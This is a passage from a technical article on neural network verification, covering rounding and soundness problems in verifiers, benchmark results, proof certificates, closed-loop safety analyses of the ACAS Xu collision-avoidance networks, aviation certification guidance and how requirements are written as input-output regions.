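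Reluplex calculates in double precision, which introduces rounding errors. SMT solvers typically use exact fractions, but Katz and colleagues say this is slower by a factor of ten or more, and a large query can take millions of pivots. To limit the errors, Reluplex avoids pivots that divide by very small numbers where possible, because these magnify earlier errors. After every 5,000 pivots, it also puts the current values into the original equations and adds up the discrepancies. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations in a short series of pivots, which introduces less error than the earlier, longer series. Most of their experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

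Katz and colleagues state that these safeguards do not guarantee soundness. For example, the check covers only the current values of the variables, but an UNSAT answer also depends on bounds that Reluplex derived earlier. If rounding made one of those bounds slightly too tight, the solver may already have discarded a case that contains a counterexample.

The errors that came to light were instead false counterexamples to property 2 on two networks, which Wang and colleagues attributed to rounding. They were probably right about both networks, although later runs of nnenum and ReluVal seemed to contradict them about one. Kaulen and colleagues list the verdict on every ACAS Xu query in the 2025 competition. If the queries follow the order of the networks, as they appear to, property 2 holds on three of the 36 networks, including the disputed one, where nnenum now proves it in under two seconds.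 Reluplex should therefore probably have returned 33 counterexamples and three proofs, not 35 and one.

A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample, and rounding can produce one. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a node adds one value of at most 1 and two values of at most 0.004 each. The sum can reach 1.008, which violates a requirement that it be at most 1.005. But if the verifier starts with 1 and adds the smaller bounds one at a time, it rounds back to 1.00 after each addition and wrongly reports that the requirement holds.

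| Step | Exact | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.004 | 1.004 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Add another 0.004 | 1.008 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Rounding to the nearest number gives an upper bound of 1.00, so the verifier "proves" the false requirement. Rounding up gives 1.02, which is higher than necessary but safe. A verifier that uses *outward rounding* rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so its interval always contains the exact one. This makes the bounds slightly looser, and the verifier in the example could no longer prove the true claim that the sum is at most 1.01. In double precision the loss is usually far too small to matter, unless the property holds with almost no margin or very large numbers cancel inside the network.

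In methods that carry formulas through the network, rounding an input's coefficient up raises the formula's value only where that input is positive, so the verifier also has to add an allowance for the rounding to the constant term.

Many fast verifiers run on software written for training networks, which rounds results to the nearest floating-point number and usually offers no other rounding mode. Ladner and colleagues collected descriptions of 13 competing tools in 2026. In these descriptions, only PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, and only for calculations on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 but on one with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover all its 2026 answers.

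### Tests with known answers

A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, so researchers have built queries whose answers they know in advance.

The counterexamples planted in *SoundnessBench* must be hard to find. If a verifier's initial attack finds one, the proof procedure never runs, so its bugs stay hidden. The tests revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

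The 2025 competition included 50 such queries. The correct answer to each was SAT, meaning that a counterexample exists. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 correctly. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples but reported 12 of the false properties as proved. CORA found no counterexamples and reported 18 of the properties as proved. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than another team's would be.

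The SAT ReLU benchmark, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, tests both kinds of answer by translating 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable, into networks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 queries correctly. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV made no mistakes but left 41, 56 and 82 queries unanswered, respectively. SobolBox got 10 right and 33 wrong.

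NeuralSAT and CORA thus had perfect scores on SAT ReLU but produced 30 false proofs between them on SoundnessBench. The SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, while those in SoundnessBench include convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. Perhaps the faults are in code that the verifiers never run on the simpler networks.

The table shows the number of wrong answers in the main track for the seven tools that entered both years. A reported counterexample counts as wrong if the tool supplied no valid input for it. The organisers scored the 2025 results twice. The second time, they also accepted counterexamples that missed the forbidden region by up to 10⁻⁶.

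| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

A tolerance of one millionth raised the total number of errors for 2025 from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounts for most of the increase, with 382 more errors on the sentence classifiers alone. The 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench count as errors only in the second column, presumably because the network's outputs on the counterexamples fell just short of the forbidden region when the organisers ran it.

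Neither column gives the true number of false proofs. The exact scoring misses some, as SoundnessBench shows. The tolerance can cause correct proofs to be counted as errors, because it changes the query. If an output must stay below 0.5 and its true maximum is 0.4999995, the property holds, yet the relaxed rule accepts the maximum as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct.

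The counts also include mistakes unrelated to proofs. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers in 2026. Its developer, David Shriver, partly blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Another test for unsoundness, used by the tool ACT, is to run the network on sample inputs and check that the results lie within the bounds the tool has computed. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but only if some sample produces one. Tests with known answers can also miss bugs, since a verifier that passes them all may still give a wrong answer on another network.

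### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can make an UNSAT answer checkable by recording the reasons for it in a *proof certificate*. The program that checks the certificate can be far simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search. Katz and colleagues listed this approach as future work in 2017.

For linear constraints, the certificate comes from a result known as Farkas' lemma. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply each inequality by some non-negative number and add them up so that the variables cancel and an obviously false statement remains. In the earlier simplex example, x ≤ 1, z ≤ 1 and x + z ≥ 2.5 cannot all be true. Writing the last one as −x − z ≤ −2.5 and adding all three gives

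0 ≤ −0.5.

The multipliers, here 1, 1 and 1, are the certificate. The simplex method may have to run for a long time to find them, but checking them takes one multiplication and one addition per term.

A query about a network also has ReLUs, so the certificate has to record the search tree. In the earlier example, the network computes |x| for inputs from −1 to 1, and the query is whether its output can reach 1.5. Its ReLUs are f₁ = ReLU(x) and f₂ = ReLU(−x). The verifier splits on f₁, which gives two cases.

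If the first ReLU is active, then x ≥ 0 and f₁ = x. As before, the second ReLU must then be inactive, so f₂ = 0. The certificate records this step separately because it uses the definition of a ReLU and not just linear arithmetic. The remaining constraints are

- f₁ − x = 0
- x ≤ 1
- f₂ ≤ 0
- −f₁ − f₂ ≤ −1.5

and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5. If the first ReLU is inactive, then f₁ = 0 and f₂ = −x. Since −x ≤ 1, the same kind of addition gives 0 ≤ −0.5 again.

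The proof checker checks that the cases cover every possibility, that each recorded ReLU step is valid, and that the multipliers at each leaf of the tree produce a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions because it performs only a few operations per leaf.

Rounding in the verifier then matters much less. Suppose the verifier stores 0.9999 instead of 1 as the multiplier for f₁ − x = 0. The variables no longer cancel completely, and the sum becomes

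0.0001x − 0.0001f₁ ≤ −0.5.

But x is at least 0 and f₁ is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at least −0.0001, and the statement is still false. If rounding has changed the multipliers so much that no contradiction remains, the checker rejects the certificate, and the user learns that this case needs to be re-examined.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On ACAS Xu queries, Marabou produced a certificate in almost all cases and needed little extra time. Their checker is a C++ program that could contain bugs, so Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used the prover to show that the new version is correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025).

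The certificates can be large. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network to prove property 1, so each search tree had about as many leaves. An ACAS Xu network has 305 equations, one for each ReLU and each output. Storing one 8-byte multiplier per equation at each leaf would take about 90 MB, while the network itself needs about 53 KB. For the drone query that α,β-CROWN split into 1.1 billion subproblems, if half of the subproblems were leaves, even one kilobyte per leaf would come to roughly 550 GB.

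A less obvious drawback of certificates is that they restrict the choice of methods. PICID, for example, does not use fast bounding methods for this reason. In principle, the slopes α and multipliers β of α,β-CROWN could serve as certificates, since any permitted values give a valid bound. A checker could repeat the bound calculation once for each leaf, with outward rounding, without having to optimise these values.

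Certificates would also make it less important who or what wrote the verifier. For example, if a small checker confirmed each proof, users of the AI-written vibecheck would not have to rely on its clean record in the competition. The competition does not yet require certificates, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

A checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement if the verifier misreads the network file or someone has written the wrong property. The certificates described here also apply to the network only as computed in exact arithmetic.

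### The network that runs on the device

When numbers are rounded, the order of additions can change the result, unlike in exact arithmetic. Suppose a node adds 1000, −1000 and 1 on the three-digit computer. Adding from left to right gives 1. If the computer adds 1000 and 1 first, it gets 1001, rounds this to 1000, subtracts 1000 and ends with 0.

Suppose the requirement is a sum of at least 0.5. A verifier that adds from left to right never rounds, so even with outward rounding its interval contains only 1. It correctly proves the requirement for exact arithmetic, but a device that adds in the other order violates it. The same happens in the 32-bit format with 100 million in place of 1000.

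Devices add numbers in different orders. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors and then combines the partial results. How the software splits the sum depends on the chip, the size of the layer and the number of inputs processed at once. Some chips round once after a multiplication and an addition, while others round after each operation. Networks also often run in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three decimal digits, so their precision is close to that of the three-digit computer.

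Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that interval analysis and similar methods can bound a network's exact output without bounding the output that a device actually computes. They also built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They designed these networks to deceive, so this does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour. The result matters most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they do not trust.

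With ordinary networks the differences are usually tiny, but they can still change the result in borderline cases. In 2025, the competition's organisers found for the first time that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another. In 2026 they fixed the software versions and ran every counterexample on a CPU. The input had to lie within the input region, with no tolerance. If the output missed the forbidden region by no more than 10⁻⁴, they accepted the answer but did not treat it as refuting another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not establish which are right, because the reference software also rounds.

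One way to allow for the device's rounding is to prove the property with a margin. Suppose a node multiplies n values by weights and adds up the products t₁, ..., tₙ. Whatever the order, the rounding error is at most about

n × u × (|t₁| + ... + |tₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format. Most nodes in an ACAS Xu network add 50 products and a bias, so the error is at most about three millionths of the sum of the absolute values. For the node that adds 100 million, −100 million and 1, the formula gives about 36, which is a clear warning. A verifier could widen the range of every node by this amount and carry the wider ranges forward. The resulting proof would cover every order of addition at that precision, but the extra width grows from layer to layer and can make a true property impossible to prove.

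*Quantised* networks avoid much of the problem. They store weights and node values as small whole numbers, often using 8 bits each. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter as long as no sum exceeds the range the device can store. A verifier can then analyse the exact function that the device computes.

The device has to scale each sum back to 8 bits before the next layer. This turns the straight line of an active ReLU into a step function with up to 256 levels, so a verifier that splits a ReLU into two linear cases no longer describes the node exactly. Verifying the original network and quantising it afterwards doesn't work either, because rounding the weights changes the function.

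Experience with such networks in the competition is limited. One benchmark contains three traffic-sign classifiers in which nearly all the weights are either 1 or −1, an extreme form of quantisation. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to settle any of the benchmark's 45 queries. It found counterexamples for 43 of them and did not prove that the property held for any.

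## Does a proved property mean that the aircraft will avoid a collision?

No, because each of the ten ACAS Xu properties is *open-loop*, meaning that it concerns one evaluation of one network. In a real encounter, the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, the turn changes the distance and the angles, and a second later the system runs again on the new inputs. It may then use a different one of the 45 networks if the previous advisory or τ (the time to loss of vertical separation) has changed.

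A *closed-loop* property concerns the whole sequence. The usual closed-loop property for ACAS Xu is that the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

### Right at every step, wrong overall

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude fly straight at each other, each at 500 feet per second, from 20,000 feet apart. The property requires the system to advise a strong turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and within 20,000 feet. The network used after a strong left advisory always advises strong right, and the network used after a strong right advisory always advises strong left. Both networks satisfy the property on every input.

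The aircraft turns 3 degrees to the left, then 3 degrees back, then left again, so its heading averages 1.5 degrees left of its original course. It moves only about 260 feet sideways in the 20 seconds before it meets the other aircraft, which results in a near mid-air collision. A steady left turn would have moved it about 4,800 feet. Examining either network alone would not reveal a fault.

The real properties have a similar weakness. Property 3, which Katz and colleagues proved on 42 networks, forbids COC when a fast intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching. At the speeds in the property, the aircraft close those 300 feet in less than a sixth of a second. The system runs once a second, so most head-on encounters pass through the box between two evaluations. When an evaluation falls inside the box, the aircraft meet less than a second later, and a strong turn moves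 the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. So if no vertical separation is left, every encounter in the box ends in a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises.

An open-loop proof also takes the inputs as given. If a sensor reports the wrong position for the intruder, the network may give an advisory that suits the reported position but not the actual one. The pilot may also respond late, or turn faster or slower than advised.

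### Following every possible encounter forwards

One way to prove a closed-loop property is to keep track of all the situations that an encounter could have reached by each second. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises them to turn. The method divides the input space into small boxes, called cells, and proceeds as follows:

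1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere in the cell.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate bounds on the situation one second later.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps those bounds. These are the cells for the next second.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the marked cells ever include a near mid-air collision, the proof fails. If the set of marked cells stops changing without including one, the system is safe for all later times too.

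Step 2 consists of ordinary open-loop queries. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and nine possible advisories. With 653,600 cells, there were 52.5 million queries, which ReluVal solved in about five and a half hours of processor time.

The marked set contains every situation that can occur, but also some that cannot, and these extra situations accumulate. Suppose each cell covers 10 feet of altitude, and an aircraft that starts between 0 and 10 feet climbs 4 feet per second. After one second it is between 4 and 14 feet. That range overlaps two cells, so the method records 0 to 20 feet. A second later it calculates 4 to 24 feet and records 0 to 30. The true range is always 10 feet wide, while the recorded range grows by 10 feet every second and its lower end stays at 0. One-foot cells would remove the error in this example, but would require ten times as many cells,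 or a thousand times as many if three inputs were each divided ten times as finely. Julian and Kochenderfer used small cells only where the aircraft were close to danger.

The networks also add to the growth. If a cell lies on the border between two advisories, the method assumes that any point in the cell could produce either one. The marked set may then include an aircraft that keeps alternating between left and right, even though the real system would never do so.

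Bounding each quantity separately also brings back the dependency problem of interval methods. Let h be the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft, v the aircraft's climb rate and a its acceleration, and suppose the intruder flies level. One second later,

h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

The highest h′ requires the lowest acceleration a, and the highest v′ requires the highest a, but separate bounds on h′ and v′ allow both at once. Julian and Kochenderfer excluded many such cases by adding the condition 2h′ + v′ = 2h − v, which holds for every value of a.

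### What the forward proofs assume

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds immediately. After a climb or descend advisory, the pilot accelerates at 12.2 or 13.4 feet per second squared, plus or minus δ. In this system, a near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and within 500 feet horizontally.

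| δ (feet per second squared) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation runs out (feet) | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

The 12 feet in the last row may result from the accumulated error, so it does not show that the aircraft could really come that close.

The proof also failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the intruder is just above the aircraft and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The aircraft rises past the intruder, the system reverses its advice, and the pilot may again be following the previous advisory. The proof succeeded with an added rule that prevents a second reversal.

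The analysis of HorizontalCAS took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and assumed that the intruder flies straight and the pilot turns at exactly the specified rate. Under those assumptions, they proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet. The proof no longer held when the turn rates deviated slightly. They then retrained the networks on a table that penalized alerts less, and the new networks tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but gave more alerts.

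The method failed when position errors could reach 5% of the distance. Many cells then permitted both strong left and strong right regardless of the previous advisory, so the system might keep reversing until the aircraft met, as in the constructed encounter above. The method also failed when both aircraft had the same speed. This limit is partly physical, since no advisory can guarantee escape from a pursuing intruder that is at least as agile.

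The ACAS Xu networks are harder to analyse because the two speeds are inputs rather than constants. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) applied forward analysis to them in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, as did Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) in *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables*. According to Bak and Tran, such analyses had covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting situations.

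### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to cover all starting situations and all speeds by working backward from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so if the networks fail under them, the failure can't be attributed to the sensors or the pilot.

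They also changed the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. Each region then contains only finitely many different inputs, so one can run the network on all of them and does not need a verifier. The search works like this:

1. Take a small set of near mid-air collisions and assume some advisory for the last second.
2. Reverse the motion to find where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a known advisory this calculation is exact.
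3. Run the networks on the rounded inputs in that earlier set, and keep only the parts where a network really gives the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat until nothing is left, which means that no encounter leads to those collisions, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

If the search reached the beginning, it had found a complete encounter that ended in a near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran then simulated that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the simulation did not end in a near mid-air collision, they refined the grid and searched again.

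The first attempt used a coarse grid, with 1,267,200 sets of collisions to check. Finding an encounter in which the original networks also failed usually took less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four such encounters in detail.

| Aircraft's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away |
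| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | The system turned the aircraft into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | Right turns continued until the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

The encounter with the 114-feet-per-second aircraft is the most worrying. The intruder starts over 11 miles away, behind and to the left. The system advises COC for seven seconds, then right turns for the remaining 54 seconds, which turn the aircraft through almost 90 degrees. The two aircraft end up 254 feet apart. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if neither had turned. None of the ten properties covers any step of this encounter, so the system could satisfy all ten and still bring the aircraft this close.

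In the encounter with the 964-feet-per-second aircraft, τ falls from 75 seconds to zero and the advisory changes twice, so the system uses ten different networks. In the slowest encounter, the late switch happens when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and the angle θ, one of the network's inputs, jumps from −π to π. The input changes by its full range even though the situation hardly changes. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

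Some of the speeds are unusual, such as an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour), which is close to the speed of sound. But the aircraft in the slowest encounter fly at about 76 and 266 miles per hour, which are ordinary speeds. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table that the networks compress, so their results do not show how many of the failures the compression caused. The failure in which the system reacted immediately might also have happened with the table, if the table had the same limit on range.

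They did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof applies to the system with rounding and does not imply that the original networks are safe. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in half a second, so a near mid-air collision could occur between two checks. Because the proof covers every starting distance, it would probably catch many of these cases at a slightly different distance, but perhaps not all.

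Random simulation was much less effective at finding the failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the same batch size as in the earlier certification work. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near mid-air collisions. None of these involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, so simulation missed cases like the one at 390 feet per second. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, only about one batch in 14 would be expected to contain any near mid-air collisions.

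### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Closed-loop tools have their own annual comparison, which does not rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) handled 12 benchmarks, including a cruise controller, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. CORA, for example, proved 14 of 23 queries, found violations in seven and left two undecided. It gave most answers in less than ten seconds.

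The queries are narrow, though. The cruise-control benchmark covers only the five seconds after the car in front brakes, and the initial speed of each car may vary by only 0.2. CORA proved that a controller can balance a pole on a cart, but only after its developers had reduced the range of every starting value to 40% of what the benchmark specifies. On the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft seemed stable, but the computed set "explodes over time", so CORA could not decide the query either way. On a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of inputs.

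One benchmark uses VerticalCAS networks. The aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending towards it, with 25 seconds left before they lose horizontal separation. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for the next ten seconds. CORA's developers ran one version in which the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted acceleration range, and another in which the pilot always chooses the worst value. They did not check every acceleration a pilot might choose.

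| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

These violations don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof. The benchmark counts it as a violation when the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically, even if they will not be close horizontally for at least another 15 seconds. No network could have passed at the two fastest descent rates. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is 99.5 feet above it two seconds later, even if the pilot immediately applies the strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows.

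The verdict can also depend on how a tool models the control loop. The tool immrax assumes that the controller acts continuously, while the other tools assume that each output stays fixed until the next update. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) note in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that this difference led to different results on two benchmarks in the previous year.

### Keeping part of the table

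Another approach is to use the network only where it agrees with the lookup table, and the table everywhere else. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues designed such a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the input space into boxes with the table's grid points at their corners. A network passes on a box if every advisory it can give there is one the table gives for that box. A fast approximate verifier checks each box first, and complete verifiers, including Reluplex, check the boxes it cannot settle.

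The table entries for the boxes that fail go into a small extract called a safety net. During flight, a program checks whether the current situation lies in one of those boxes. If so, the system uses the stored table entry. Otherwise, it runs the network. Damour and colleagues built this for τ = 0 and one fixed pair of speeds, which left 304,000 boxes.

Christensen and colleagues use a simpler check in their safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They run the networks on every grid point and store the points where the answer is wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of the points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. With the stored exceptions, the systems take up 4.8 and 223 megabytes respectively. Even a poor network can be made safe in this sense by storing more exceptions. But the guarantee covers only the grid points, so the system has to round every real situation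 to the nearest one. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so one could analyse it with Bak and Tran's backward search.

Boniol and colleagues convert the table into binary decision diagrams instead of using a network. The diagrams reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the digits of the inputs, and store identical parts only once. They give exactly the table's advisory at every grid point.

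Both this method and the safety nets of Christensen and colleagues keep only the best advisory and discard the scores. That may be a problem when there are several intruders because, according to Julian and Kochenderfer, systems like ACAS X use the scores to choose an advisory in such encounters.

None of these designs proves that the aircraft will avoid a collision. They show that the compressed system does what the table does, so any evidence that the table is safe applies to it too. The table's designers weighed the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts and did not require the risk to be zero.

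### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation does not yet have a finished standard for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing one together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

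In Europe, the most detailed guidance is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, which reached Issue 02 in 2024. According to Christensen and colleagues, its objectives require applicants to verify the trained network against its requirements, and then the version that runs on the aircraft. Applicants must also show that the network is stable and robust throughout its intended operating conditions, and give bounds on how well it generalises beyond its training data.

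Formal verification can supply evidence for the first of these tasks if the requirement is an input-output property. It can also supply evidence for stability and robustness. A proof about exact arithmetic is weaker evidence for the version on the aircraft, for the reasons given in the previous section. For generalisation, Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point is better than a statistical bound because it leaves no error at those points. This is their reading of the objectives, not a ruling by EASA.

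EASA has since opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance, which would extend it to reinforcement learning and other techniques. EASA also began consulting on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, and a second is due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

The ten ACAS Xu properties would contribute little to an application for certification. Damour and colleagues do not consider them sufficient, and point out that the properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard. They treat the lookup table as the requirement, so their verifiers check whether the network agrees with it.

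## Which requirements can be written as regions of inputs and outputs?

ACAS Xu's requirements are unusually easy to write as regions because each of its five inputs measures something physical, such as a distance or a speed. Even so, Katz and colleagues, who wrote its properties, did not treat every violation as an error. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" (COC) not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Nearly all the networks violated it, and Katz and colleagues accepted this because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

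This explains only part of the result. In any counterexample to property 2, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right all score better than COC. If the previous advisory was weak left, a preference for repeating it can explain why weak left scores better than COC, but not why the other three do.

The property itself may be wrong. It applies to intruders in every direction, including straight ahead. At the speeds and distances it covers, an aircraft flying straight at the intruder would reach it in 44 to 56 seconds, so a turn may be good advice. Comparing the networks with the lookup table would help determine whether the property or the networks are wrong, as it did for property 8. If the table also ranks COC last at the counterexamples to property 2, the networks reproduce the table correctly and the property needs rewriting. A verifier can't show which is wrong, because it only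 checks whether the inequalities hold.

### When the inputs are pixels

For a camera system, one might want to prove that the network detects a pedestrian in every picture that contains one. The output region is easy to write, but the input region is hard to write because each input is the brightness of one pixel, and a pedestrian can appear anywhere in the picture, in light or dark clothes.

A single set of linear inequalities cannot describe exactly the pictures that show a pedestrian. If two points satisfy the inequalities, so does every point on the straight line between them. For example, a black-and-white photograph of a pedestrian, with brightness from 0 to 1, and its negative both show a pedestrian. The point halfway between them has a brightness of 0.5 at every pixel, so any such region that contains both photographs also contains a plain grey picture with no pedestrian. One could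 use many small regions instead, but someone would have to decide for each region whether all its pictures show a pedestrian, and a program that could do this reliably would make the network unnecessary.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. This requires a picture that a person has already labelled and a distance from it, but no definition of a pedestrian.

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. They let each input change by up to a set distance, and tried five distances from 0.01 to 0.1.

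| Point | Largest distance proved | Smallest distance with a counterexample | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 |
| 2 | 0.1 | none found | about 7,400 |
| 3 | 0.1 | none found | 1,452 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 |
| 5 | 0.1 | none found | 20,462 |

The distances probably refer to inputs rescaled so that each one's full range is about 1. If so, a distance of 0.05 lets the intruder move about 3,000 feet nearer or farther and 18 degrees around the aircraft. The right advisory can easily change over such a region, so the counterexamples at points 1 and 4 may not be faults. Any network that gives more than one advisory must switch between them somewhere, and it cannot be robust at points close to the switch. Katz and colleagues note that the acceptable distance must be set separately for each point.

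For images, the permitted changes are usually too small to change the correct label. But a proof of local robustness does not show that the network's label is correct. A network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, which is why certified accuracy also requires the correct label. The proof covers only the neighbourhood of one picture, and the pictures that a car's camera takes tomorrow will almost certainly lie outside the neighbourhoods of all the test pictures. Many changes that people would consider trivial also fall outside the neighbourhood. If a picture with a sharp edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change by their full range, over a hundred times the 2/255 that a typical proof allows.

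### Letting a second network describe the inputs

A generative model can cover larger changes that still look natural. In one benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues, a first network takes a picture of a handwritten digit and a few numbers that describe a slant, and produces the slanted picture. A second network classifies the result. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks every slant within a certain range. The pixels can change a great deal, but the input region is still simple.

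The proof then depends on how well the generator represents real pictures. In the road-scene benchmark mentioned earlier, the second network's distance estimate must be close to the distance requested from the generator. Suppose the generator draws the car 12 metres away when the request is 10, and the second network mistakes 12 metres for 10. The combined network passes, even though the second network would misjudge a real car. Such matching errors are plausible because the two networks were trained together, each learning from the other's outputs. A counterexample is also ambiguous, since either network could have caused it.

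In effect, the generator defines "a picture of a car 10 metres away". It learned that definition from examples, as the network under test did, and nobody has proved the definition correct.

### Requirements that need extra calculation

Many requirements that do not look like regions become regions if one adds a few operations to the network. For example, a requirement might say that an output y must stay within 0.1 of twice the input x. The permitted outputs depend on the input, so they do not form a fixed region. If one passes x through to the end of the network and adds a final node that computes y − 2x, the requirement becomes that this node stays between −0.1 and 0.1. A benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing controller uses this construction to check that the controller stays close to a simpler linear model.

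In a benchmark from electrical engineering, a network predicts how much power each generator in a grid should supply. A second part, which involves no learning, calculates how far the prediction violates physical limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line. This calculation uses sines, cosines and squares, which the first version of VNN-LIB could not express. The property is just an upper limit on the violation.

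These constructions depend on writing the requirement as a formula, so they do not help with a property like "contains a pedestrian", which has no formula.

### Comparing two runs of the same network

Some requirements relate the outputs for two different inputs. *Monotonicity*, for example, means that a larger input must not lead to a smaller output. Databases use networks to estimate how many records a search will return. A search for people aged 20 to 40 cannot return fewer records than a search for people aged 20 to 30, so the estimate should not be lower either. In another benchmark, Collins Aerospace applies monotonicity to networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last.

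To check that a network f is monotonic, one places two copies of it side by side, with the same weights but separate inputs. A counterexample is a pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ with x₁ ≤ x₂ but f(x₁) > f(x₂). The verifier can handle this as an ordinary query about a single larger network, but the number of ReLUs doubles, from 300 to 600 for ACAS Xu.

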